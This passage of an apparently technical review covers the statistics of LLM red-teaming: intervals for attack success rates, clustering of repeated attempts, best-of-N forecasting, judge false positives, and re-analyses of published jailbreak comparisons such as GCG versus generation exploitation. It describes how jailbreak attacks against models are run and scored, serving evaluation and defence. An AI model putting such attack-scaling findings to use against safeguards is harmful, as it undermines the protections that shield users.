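Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Bayesian interval with a Jeffreys prior scored slightly better on a measure that combines width and coverage, but Arawjo wanted a non-Bayesian method for consistency. The Clopper-Pearson interval was about two points wider than Wilson on average, but its coverage never fell below 95%. The extra width seems acceptable when a developer has to defend a safety claim to a regulator.

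The *bootstrap* did no better than the normal approximation. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the attack failed on all 50 goals, every new sample also consists of 50 failures, so the interval is 0% to 0%. With one success on 50 goals, the bootstrap gives 0% to 6%, while the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10.5%. Drawing more samples does not help, because they add no information about goals the team never tested. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples for each data set and still found poor coverage. Even Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated sampling schemes or statistics.

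Bootstrap intervals for the difference between two models on the same items were worse still, with 62.9% coverage for 15 simulated items and 88.6% for 100. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. A "smoothed" bootstrap, which adds a little random noise, worked for graded scores but not for success-or-failure results.

To compare two models on the same items, Arawjo recommends the *Bonett-Price interval*. It adds one imaginary item on which only the first model succeeds and one on which only the second does, then applies the normal approximation. Its coverage averaged 97.9% and was 91.7% in the worst setting, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price for its coverage and speed, but the difference in coverage is small. With only 300 data sets per setting, a measured coverage of 90%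 could be off by more than three points. The Bayesian method also detected real differences slightly more often (24.4% vs. 20.4% of the time).

More seriously, Arawjo reports that the paired Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Bowyer and colleagues could not have seen this, because their simulations stopped at 100. The cause is probably the way they calculate the interval. Their code draws 10,000 combinations of true rates and correlation from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the results. With more items, the results become more precise and fewer draws fit them, so the interval depends on a handful of draws. If so, the fault is in the computation, and more draws or a better algorithm would fix it.

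### Tests and corrections

The mid-p version of McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends for paired successes and failures, had a false positive rate of 1.9%, compared with 1.0% for the exact version. It detected 33.2% of real differences, while the exact version detected 28.4%. In the mid-p version's worst setting, its false positive rate reached 7.7%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test was slightly more sensitive than the mid-p version but disagreed with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often.

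The two recommended methods can still disagree. If attacks succeed on five of 50 goals with one model and on none with the other, the mid-p value is 3.1%, which is significant, but the Bonett-Price interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to 19.2 points, so it includes zero. A team with a result like this should report both and not base a claim on either.

For many comparisons at once, Arawjo recommends widening each interval with the *Šidák correction*, which gives each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m), or 99.89% for 45 pairs. For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's procedure with 30 or more items and Shaffer's with fewer. But if any model in the comparison has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo advises Shaffer's procedure for the whole set, because Romano and Wolf's can produce too many false positives. This exception matters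 for red teams. In the table from Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 has fewer than five successes in six of its nine cells, so Shaffer's procedure would apply to any comparison that includes one of those cells.

The choice of correction had little effect on how often the simulations identified the best of several models. With success-or-failure outcomes, they identified it 21.0% of the time using Bonferroni and 22.8% using either Shaffer or Romano and Wolf.

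Arawjo also tested the methods on real results from eight prompts that sorted customer support messages, drawing 20 messages at random from 120 and treating the results on all 120 as the truth. After a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett-Price intervals. However, with the Bonett-Price intervals, the analysis could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 messages, compared with 97% when 80 messages were drawn.

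Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is a judgement call, made partly because it is hard to control false positives in such small samples without losing the ability to detect real differences. Intervals can still be valid below 15 items. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage even with ten goals, and for zero successes its upper limit is 30.8%. If a team publishes only "0% ASR" because its software printed no interval, readers won't see how little the study can show and may conclude far too much.

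### True rates of 1% to 5%

The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues provide little evidence about well-defended models. If true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one in 20 is below 5%. Their extra experiments came closest with a fixed rate of 95%, which is equivalent to 5% with successes and failures swapped. Arawjo included 2% and 5% but mostly reported averages over all rates. Most of the real tests in that study measured general knowledge and reasoning, but two, SALAD-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, are about safety.

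For a single rate, we can calculate coverage exactly instead of simulating it. The coverage at any true rate is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain that rate. The table gives the exact coverage of 95% intervals for 50 independent goals.

| True rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 91.1% | 98.6% | 91.1% |
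| 2% | 63.5% | 92.2% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 96.2% |

When a test produces no successes, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses any true rate above zero. Its coverage therefore can't exceed the chance of seeing at least one success. For that chance to reach 95%, a team needs about 3/p goals, where p is the true rate, by the same calculation as the rule of three. At a true rate of 1%, this means 299 goals. "A few hundred" is therefore not always enough. If a team tested all 520 AdvBench goals on a model with a true rate of 0.2%, it would see no successes about 35% of the time.

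Testing more goals can lower the coverage. At a true rate of 5%, the coverage of the normal approximation drops from 92.0% with 50 goals to 87.7% with 100. With 100 goals, the interval ends at 3.0% after one success and at 4.7% after two, so both miss the true rate. With 50 goals, the interval after one success reaches 5.9% and includes it.

The Wilson interval's coverage also falls below 95% at some very low or high rates. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), its lowest coverage was 89%, for 11 results and a true rate of 95%. The paper's preferred method, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds about two successes and two failures before applying the normal approximation, and its coverage never fell below 92.5%. Wilson coverage can be even lower when the true rate is close to zero. With 50 goals and a true rate of 0.35%, it is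 84%, because a single success gives an interval that starts just above the true rate.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson intervals for as few as three runs and describes their coverage as close to the stated level. That is too optimistic for rare failures. When the true failure rate is 5%, intervals from three runs contain it only 86% of the time.

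The direction in which an interval misses also matters for safety claims. At the three rates in the table, a Wilson interval misses only when the team sees unusually many successes, so it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. At 1% and 2%, almost all of the normal approximation's misses occur when the team sees no successes, which makes the model look perfectly safe. A developer who wants an upper limit on a low success rate can therefore rely on the Wilson interval despite its imperfect coverage. The inventor of an attack who wants to show that its success rate is above some low figure should use Clopper-Pearson, because the Wilson interval's lower end is too high too often.

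### Few goals with many attempts

The clustered standard error is known to be too small, on average, when there are few clusters. It measures how far each goal's success rate lies from the average of the tested goals, and that average is always closer to them than the unknown true rate is. With ten goals, the estimated variance is on average 10% too small. It also varies a lot from one study to the next, and the multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this. Even if the goals' success rates followed a bell curve, a 95% interval from ten goals would contain the true rate only about 90% of the time.

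Red-team results are usually far from a bell curve. Suppose a model always complies on 10% of all possible goals and never on the rest. If a team draws ten goals and makes 20 attempts at each, its clustered interval will contain the true rate 65% of the time. If the team treats the 200 attempts as independent, coverage drops to 39%. More attempts at the same goals can't raise the clustered interval's coverage, but using 50 goals raises it to 88%.

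Arawjo leaves validating methods for repeated runs to future work, so the recommendations above apply only to studies with one result per goal. A team that makes repeated attempts can still apply them to its any-of-K rate, which needs no correction for clustering by goal.

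## Repeated runs on real models: how much results vary

Measuring how strong the clustering is requires results from real models, because a simulation can only show how badly an interval fails at an assumed level of clustering. Researchers measure clustering by repeating an evaluation or by drawing many small evaluations from one very large one. Most of the measurements come from capability tests in mathematics, reading and programming. Far fewer come from tests of harmful requests, and the researchers who collected suitable data seldom calculated an intraclass correlation from it.

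### One hundred problems from 100 templates, or from ten

Qiu's study of GSM-Symbolic is the most thorough of the capability studies. The benchmark's 250 templates come from 100 school mathematics questions. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer 20 versions of every template 64 times each, for a total of 320,000 answers. Qiu then drew simulated evaluations from this pool, each with 100 problems and 16 attempts per problem, and compared their scores with the score on the whole pool. The table shows the results of 1,000 draws for each design.

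| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in all four designs because its formula doesn't account for templates. With 100 templates, it was a little too wide, since each draw included a large share of the available templates. With ten templates, a team would have reported a margin of about 7 points either way, and the interval would have missed the true value half the time. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten versions of each template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

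Resampling whole templates worked well with 50 templates but not with ten, which are too few to show how much templates in general differ.

### Borrowing the correlation from other results

Qiu's remedy was to use an intraclass correlation of 0.74, estimated in a pilot on 15 questions that were not in the evaluation. With ten versions per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, and its square root is about 2.8. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by this factor gives 9.4 points, close to the actual spread of 9.2. Intervals widened this way had 93% to 98% coverage on the clustered designs.

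The same repair did not work for the any-of-16 rate, where coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot estimate of the correlation was typically 0.28, but it ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which 15 questions were in the pilot. One likely reason is that 16 attempts at a problem yield only one any-of-16 outcome, so the pilot contains much less information about this rate. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% with 20 templates and 82% with ten.

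This failure matters to red teams because they often report any-of-K rates. Reducing each goal to one outcome removes the clustering of attempts within a goal, but ten goals that paraphrase one request still form a cluster. Qiu's results suggest that an interval widened to account for such clusters can still be too narrow if it relies on a small pilot.

Clustering was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems and drew 40 tasks at a time. The standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks came from anywhere in the benchmark and 9.0 when they came from only two projects. Differences in task difficulty explained much of the small intraclass correlation, whose median fell from 0.034 to 0.012 once Qiu adjusted for how hard other systems had found each task.

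Resampling whole projects gave only 53% coverage with two projects, and it fails completely with one. An ordinary interval that ignored the projects had 83% coverage with one project. Using the correlation from earlier systems to widen the ordinary interval raised coverage to 94% or 95%, and results from three earlier systems were enough to estimate that correlation.

A pilot run takes too many responses to be worthwhile for a single evaluation. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation itself. The SWE-bench pilot needed no new responses because earlier systems' results for each task were already public. Red teams could also reuse earlier results on a set such as HarmBench if developers published the outcome for each goal.

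### Reading tests and agents

How much clustering widens the error depends on the size of the groups and how similar their members are. Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on MGSM, DROP and a second reading test, RACE-H. The last column of the table gives the approximate intraclass correlation that each ratio implies, calculated with the design-effect formula as if all groups in a test were the same size.

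| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

RACE-H and DROP both have several questions about each passage, but the correction increases RACE-H's error by only a tenth. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has three, and DROP's answers about the same passage also seem to agree more. A team therefore can't guess the size of the correction from the type of test.

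For AI agents, the clusters are repeated runs of the same task. Besides simulating 20 tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report real results for two versions of a Qwen model on five sets of about 100 office tasks each. The standard errors ranged from 3.0 to 4.2 points. With 20 runs per task, treating all the runs as independent would have given a standard error of only about 1.1 points. If every task had at least 20 runs, the published standard errors imply intraclass correlations between about 0.35 and 0.8, meaning that the models nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others.

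Agent benchmarks sample too few scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) as well as too few tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the benchmarks tried each model with so few scaffolds that even unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Sending the same harmful request again

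In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests received the same label all 20 times, usually refusal, and the rest received more than one label.

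At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% of requests changed label within five responses. At temperature zero, where a model should always give the same answer, 5% to 12% still changed label. Larsen attributes this partly to small differences in hardware calculations and partly to the judge, which accounted for at least nine of one model's 81 changes.

Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. The unstable requests were concentrated in certain topics. 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 20% of the misinformation requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The share of copyright goals in a set can therefore affect both the set's success rate and how much that rate varies between runs.

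For one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the verdict from a single response matched the verdict from many responses 92.5% of the time. The overall rate is off by less than 7.5 points, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel out. One response per goal can be good enough for estimating a one-shot rate, but it is less reliable for listing which goals the model refuses.

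A model that refuses a request in all 20 responses may still comply on rare occasions. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the strictest judge counted a success on 50% of requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a search for refusal phrases on all of them.

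A 0.7% chance of success per response, the same for all 50 requests, would be enough to produce the strictest judge's 50%. A single response to each request would then show no successes about 70% of the time, so the 0% from single responses is compatible with the 50%. The results would look the same if some requests succeeded on one response in ten and the rest never did. Nguyen and colleagues report only whether each request succeeded at least once, so readers can't tell these cases apart or calculate an intraclass correlation.

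A rate that counts any success in 100 attempts is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the model had refused every time and the judge had wrongly marked 0.7% of the refusals as successes, the result would again have been about 50%. The informal reading by hand largely agreed with the judge, which suggests that most of the successes were real, but it is the only check and the reader applied no fixed criteria.

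### Repeating an attack, or a whole run

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeated attacks instead of plain requests. They had GPT-4o write 384 attack prompts and sent each one 50 times to a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o. A third copy of the model judged the results. The attacks' success rates had one peak near zero and another well above it. Freenor and colleagues suggest describing this pattern with a mixture of Beta distributions, one for each peak.

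Freenor and colleagues chose 384 attacks because that many independent attempts give a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. They were right to base the calculation on the number of attacks, since the 19,200 responses were not independent. The margin applies to other attacks that the same generator would write against the same application. For any one attack, 50 repeats leave a margin of up to 14 points. They do not report an intraclass correlation either, and one calculated from their data would describe attacks rather than goals.

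Monteuuis and colleagues repeated whole attack runs with five different random seeds. In most set-ups the highest and lowest success rates were at most 20 percentage points apart, but in one they were 50 points apart. These runs used only ten goals, so chance alone can produce large gaps. If the outcome for each goal were a coin toss, the highest and lowest rates in five runs would differ by 50 points or more about a quarter of the time.

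They also found that part of the variation came from the judge. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row gave the same success rate as requiring one. At a temperature of 1.0, the ten-verdict rule lowered the rate by 15 to 54 points, and the largest drop was from 86% to 32%. A red team can remove this noise by running its judge at temperature zero. The judge may still be wrong, but it will mostly make the same mistakes each time.

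### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Differences between goals also determine how fast an any-of-K rate grows with K. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that uses this relationship to forecast the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per goal.

Some goals with no successes in 100 attempts may still succeed once in 300 attempts. A forecast for 1,000 attempts will be too low for these goals if it puts each goal's observed success rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^1000 and averages the results, because an observed rate of zero gives a predicted chance of zero.

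SABER instead assumes that the goals' true chances of success follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. It finds the values of α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, allowing for the fact that each count is itself noisy. Under this distribution, the expected share of goals that resist all N attempts is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. When N is large, this is close to a constant times N^(−α). Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of resisting goals by 10^(−α). The constant cancels out if the forecast starts from the observed any-of-n rate, which gives the version that Feng and colleagues prefer:

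any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α.

In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack randomly altered the text of each request, and the fitted α was 0.37. With that α, the share of goals on which every attempt fails is 0.43 times as large after 1,000 attempts as after 100. The share after 100 was roughly 25%, so the forecast for 1,000 is 10.6%, or a success rate of 89.4%. The measured success rate was 92.6%, and the obvious method gave 77.2%.

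When α is small, many goals have almost no chance of success, so the rate grows slowly. Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but this follows from their formula.

The test of SABER covered 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two models and two judges, for 12 set-ups in total. The reference results came from 10,000 attempts at every goal in every set-up, or about 19 million attempts. On average, SABER's forecast of the any-of-1,000 rate was off by 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. SABER's largest error was 6 points, and its forecasts were more often too low than too high.

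### Whether the forecast allows for the choice of goals

Feng and colleagues calculated the forecasts' plus-or-minus figures, such as 89.4% ± 1.0, by drawing 100 of the 10,000 attempts five times, always for the same 159 goals, so the figures leave out uncertainty from the choice of goals. The "ground truth" of 92.6% also applies only to those goals. If they are a random sample of similar goals, a Wilson interval for the wider population runs from about 87% to 96%. SABER's average error of 1.66 points is small compared with that range.

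The paper also gives a formula for a confidence interval, which accounts for part of this uncertainty. It calculates a 95% interval for α and puts both ends into the forecast. The choice of goals enters the calculation through the interval for α, which narrows as the number of goals grows, but the formula treats the any-of-100 rate as exactly known. In the GPT-4.1-mini example, this leaves out the larger source of error. The any-of-100 rate contributes a standard error of about 1.5 points to the forecast, compared with about 1.0 point from α.

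A team could include both parts by resampling whole goals, each with all its attempts, and repeating the entire forecast for each resample. It could also use the simpler version of SABER, which calculates the forecast from α and β alone. That version's interval can allow for the errors in both parameters.

Feng and colleagues did vary the goals in one experiment, by fitting the model to only some of the 159. The average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1 with 80 goals and 2.9 with 40. Their simulations also support using more goals rather than more attempts per goal. With 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

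The Beta distribution is an assumption, and it passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 set-ups. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures partly to an excess of goals that almost always or almost never succeed. Under a Beta distribution, every goal eventually succeeds if the attacker keeps trying, so the forecast approaches 100%. The paper also describes an extension in which a fixed share of goals can never succeed. This seems more realistic for a well-defended model, but the forecasts do not use it.

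### How strongly attempts at harmful goals cluster

The fitted values of α and β also give the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same goal, which Feng and colleagues do not calculate. For a Beta distribution, this correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). The table lists it for the six set-ups that used HarmBench's own judge. The last column shows how many independent attempts would give the same precision as ten attempts at each of 50 goals.

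| Attack | Model | One-shot rate | Intraclass correlation | Value of 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 0.63 | 75 |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.32 | 128 |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 0.28 | 140 |
| Text augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.06 | 321 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 0.17 | 199 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0.14 | 222 |

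The figures for Jailbreak-R1 on Llama are the least reliable because the Beta distribution fitted poorly there. The correlations were similar with the other judge, again ranging from 0.06 to about 0.6.

The same attack produced a correlation of 0.28 on one model and 0.06 on the other, so a team can't assume that a value from one model applies to another. It needs its own results for each goal, or earlier results for the same attack on a very similar model. Even a correlation of 0.06 matters a lot when there are many attempts per goal. With 100 attempts per goal, the design effect is about 7, so the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 2.7.

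The correlation also explains why an attack can lead on the first attempt and then fall behind. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had nearly twice the one-shot success rate of text augmentation, but its successes were concentrated on goals where it succeeded almost every time. Text augmentation succeeded on a wider range of goals and had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt.

These correlations are probably lower than many red teams would find, because every attempt in this study used a newly generated attack prompt. If a team writes one prompt for each goal and sends it repeatedly, the attempts also share that prompt's strengths and weaknesses, which can only increase the clustering. Feng and colleagues also left out the most expensive frontier models, so the table provides little evidence about models that refuse almost everything.

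None of these red-team studies measures how much different harmful goals resemble one another, so the capability tests are the only guide. In those tests, versions of one mathematics template were strongly correlated, while programming tasks from one project were hardly correlated. Paraphrases of a single harmful request are probably more like the template versions, and different requests about fraud are probably more like the programming tasks.

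## What happens when published comparisons are re-analysed

Published comparisons are often hard for outsiders to check. Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the counts behind one comparison by measuring a chart, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough. Both groups examined differences that looked convincing and found problems that error bars alone would not have revealed.

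### OpenAI's o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that o1, an early reasoning model, was a "Pareto improvement" on the leading models of the time, meaning that it complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues asked whether the results on public test sets were enough to support this claim when o1 was compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are long obsolete, but the case is still useful because both people and an automated judge assessed the responses.

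The harmful requests were the 313 goals of StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones were the 250 prompts of XSTest, which only sound dangerous (one asks about stabbing a balloon). The comparison appeared in a chart, so Beyer and colleagues counted pixels to recover the numbers. They then ran z-tests, which divide the gap between two rates by its standard error.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
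|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely (automated judge) | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests handled safely (human labels) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

Showing that o1 is better on both counts requires a significant lead in both tests. With the automated judge, its lead over Claude is significant on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. With the human labels, which Guan and colleagues gave in an appendix, the lead on harmful requests is not significant either. The automated judge rated both models less safe than the human labels did, by 4.5 percentage points for o1 and 11.1 for Claude. This difference accounts for about 6.6 of the 8.6 points by which o1 led under the judge.

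These tests treat the results as independent samples, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test might have found a significant difference on the harmless requests. o1 wrongly refused an estimated 18 of them and Claude an estimated 28. If the models shared at least 13 of these refusals, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.05, but the chart does not show the overlap. The human-labelled gap on harmful requests would be significant only if Claude had failed on nearly every goal that o1 did.

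If the human labels are treated as separate samples, they are compatible with anything from a 2.5-point lead for Claude to a 6.5-point lead for o1. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original conclusion because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal sets, but readers without access to those sets cannot check the results.

### 89% against 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a much wider gap. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own attack, generation exploitation, had a success rate of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

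Huang and colleagues gave their own attack many more attempts than GCG. For each goal, they collected 392 responses with their own method, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. With GCG, they collected one response per goal. The 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 31% is the rate for a single response. If each response to a goal has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

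As with the drug trial that counted survival over different periods, no statistical test can detect this problem. GCG tries 500 prompts per goal on its way to the final one, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging the responses to 392 of them for a fairer comparison. Without a similar adjustment, the two rates don't show which attack is better.

Huang and colleagues had presented certain settings as making the model more vulnerable. In the replication, on the 100 goals of MaliciousInstruct, more randomness raised the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts but left the success rate of a single attempt mostly unchanged. This suggests that the gain came mostly from combining random settings with many attempts and counting any success.

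Chouldechova and colleagues then applied the same idea to a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. That study gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but gave plain requests only one, and plain requests succeeded on 31% of goals with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a very random setting, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a jailbreak that succeeds on 60% of goals within 50 attempts is of little use if repeating the plain request succeeds on more.

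The goals themselves can also be flawed. One of the 16 categories in that study was political activity, which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten prompts against the policy. They found that answering would clearly violate it in one case and clearly comply with it in two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts only asked whether the model could do something, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety.

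Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that validity matters more than sampling error in these comparisons. They argue that two rates should be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the goals and the judge measure them accurately, conditions that a confidence interval assumes.

They are right that validity comes first, since a precise estimate of the wrong quantity is no help. But sampling error still matters once validity is fixed. Human labels probably made the o1 comparison more valid, but 313 goals were too few to distinguish the remaining two-point gap from sampling error.

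### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

The effect of an imperfect judge is easy to calculate for one attempt per goal. Call the judge's true positive rate TPR, which is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

expected observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

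In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the observed rates average 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. The judge's TPR and FPR therefore work out to 76% and 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not show that it errs more often towards "failure" on the first model and towards "success" on the second.

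False positives matter most when the true rate is low, because almost every response is then one the judge could wrongly flag as harmful. With a judge that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a true rate of 50% is observed as 46%, 1% as 2.9%, and 0.1% as 2.1%. The last two true rates differ tenfold, but the observed rates differ by less than a percentage point. To detect that difference reliably, a team would need about 6,000 goals per model, compared with a little over 1,000 if the judge were perfect. If a model never complies, its observed rate approaches the FPR as the team tests more goals.

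Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. If the model always refuses and the judge's errors are independent, the any-of-K formula applies with the FPR in place of p. The table shows the resulting any-of-K rates.

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 100 would therefore report success on about 63% of goals after 100 attempts. The real figure would be lower, by an unknown amount, because a judge that misreads one refusal will often misread similar refusals to the same goal. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an any-of-K rate allow for the judge's false positives and, where possible, read the flagged responses.

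*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much re-analysis can change a ranking. It covers five attacks on four open models, with goals drawn from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered 5,205 of these harmless, although its printed percentages give the opposite split. The paper then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had labelled harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

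The correction is crude because it multiplies by a single share, even though a goal with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a goal with one. It also can't recover successes that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged responses. The paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip also needs qualifying, because it tested four other judges on responses that had already triggered one judge. This leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

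### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested eight judges on a more ordinary set of responses. They ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench goals against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 real successes. The last two columns show each judge's TPR and FPR across both models, calculated from the published error counts.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | TPR | FPR |
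|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 2.4% |
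| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% |

A judge can get the overall rate right because its errors happen to cancel. GPT-4o, using a harm score and no stated criteria, missed 16 real successes and counted 16 failures as successes, so its overall rate of 4.6% matched the rate from the human labels. The two kinds of error might not cancel on another model.

The human labels show no clear difference between the models (p = 0.66), and six of the judges also put them within a percentage point of each other. The other two judges give opposite results. Llama 2 is more vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% vs. 1.9%, p = 0.03), while Llama 3 is more vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation (7.7% vs. 3.5%). After Holm correction, only the OpenAI Moderation difference remains significant (adjusted p = 0.03).

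Only the gap measured by the judge that agreed least with the human labels remains significant after re-analysis. OpenAI Moderation receives only the response, not the request, and tends to flag refusals that mention bombs or weapons. It wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama 3 and 11 from Llama 2. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of Llama 2's 22 real successes but only 10 of Llama 3's 26, mostly because it classified responses to requests for fake news and similar misinformation as unsuccessful. Both judges treat the two models' responses differently, so a significance test can correctly detect a difference, but it can't show whether that difference comes from the models' safety or the judge's mistakes.

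Even the choice of cutoff can change a low success rate more than threefold. One GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

Large gaps held up much better. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the model itself, and every judge rated it far more effective than GCG, though the lead varied from 58 to 91 points.

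The human labels are an imperfect standard. One person assigned them, wrote the criterion after a trial run, and could not always check whether a claim was false. Some disagreements are about what counts as harm rather than about facts. For example, an absurd fake news story about pirates is a success if the judge's criterion is any violent content, but a failure if the story has to be believable.

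### An interval for the choice of judge

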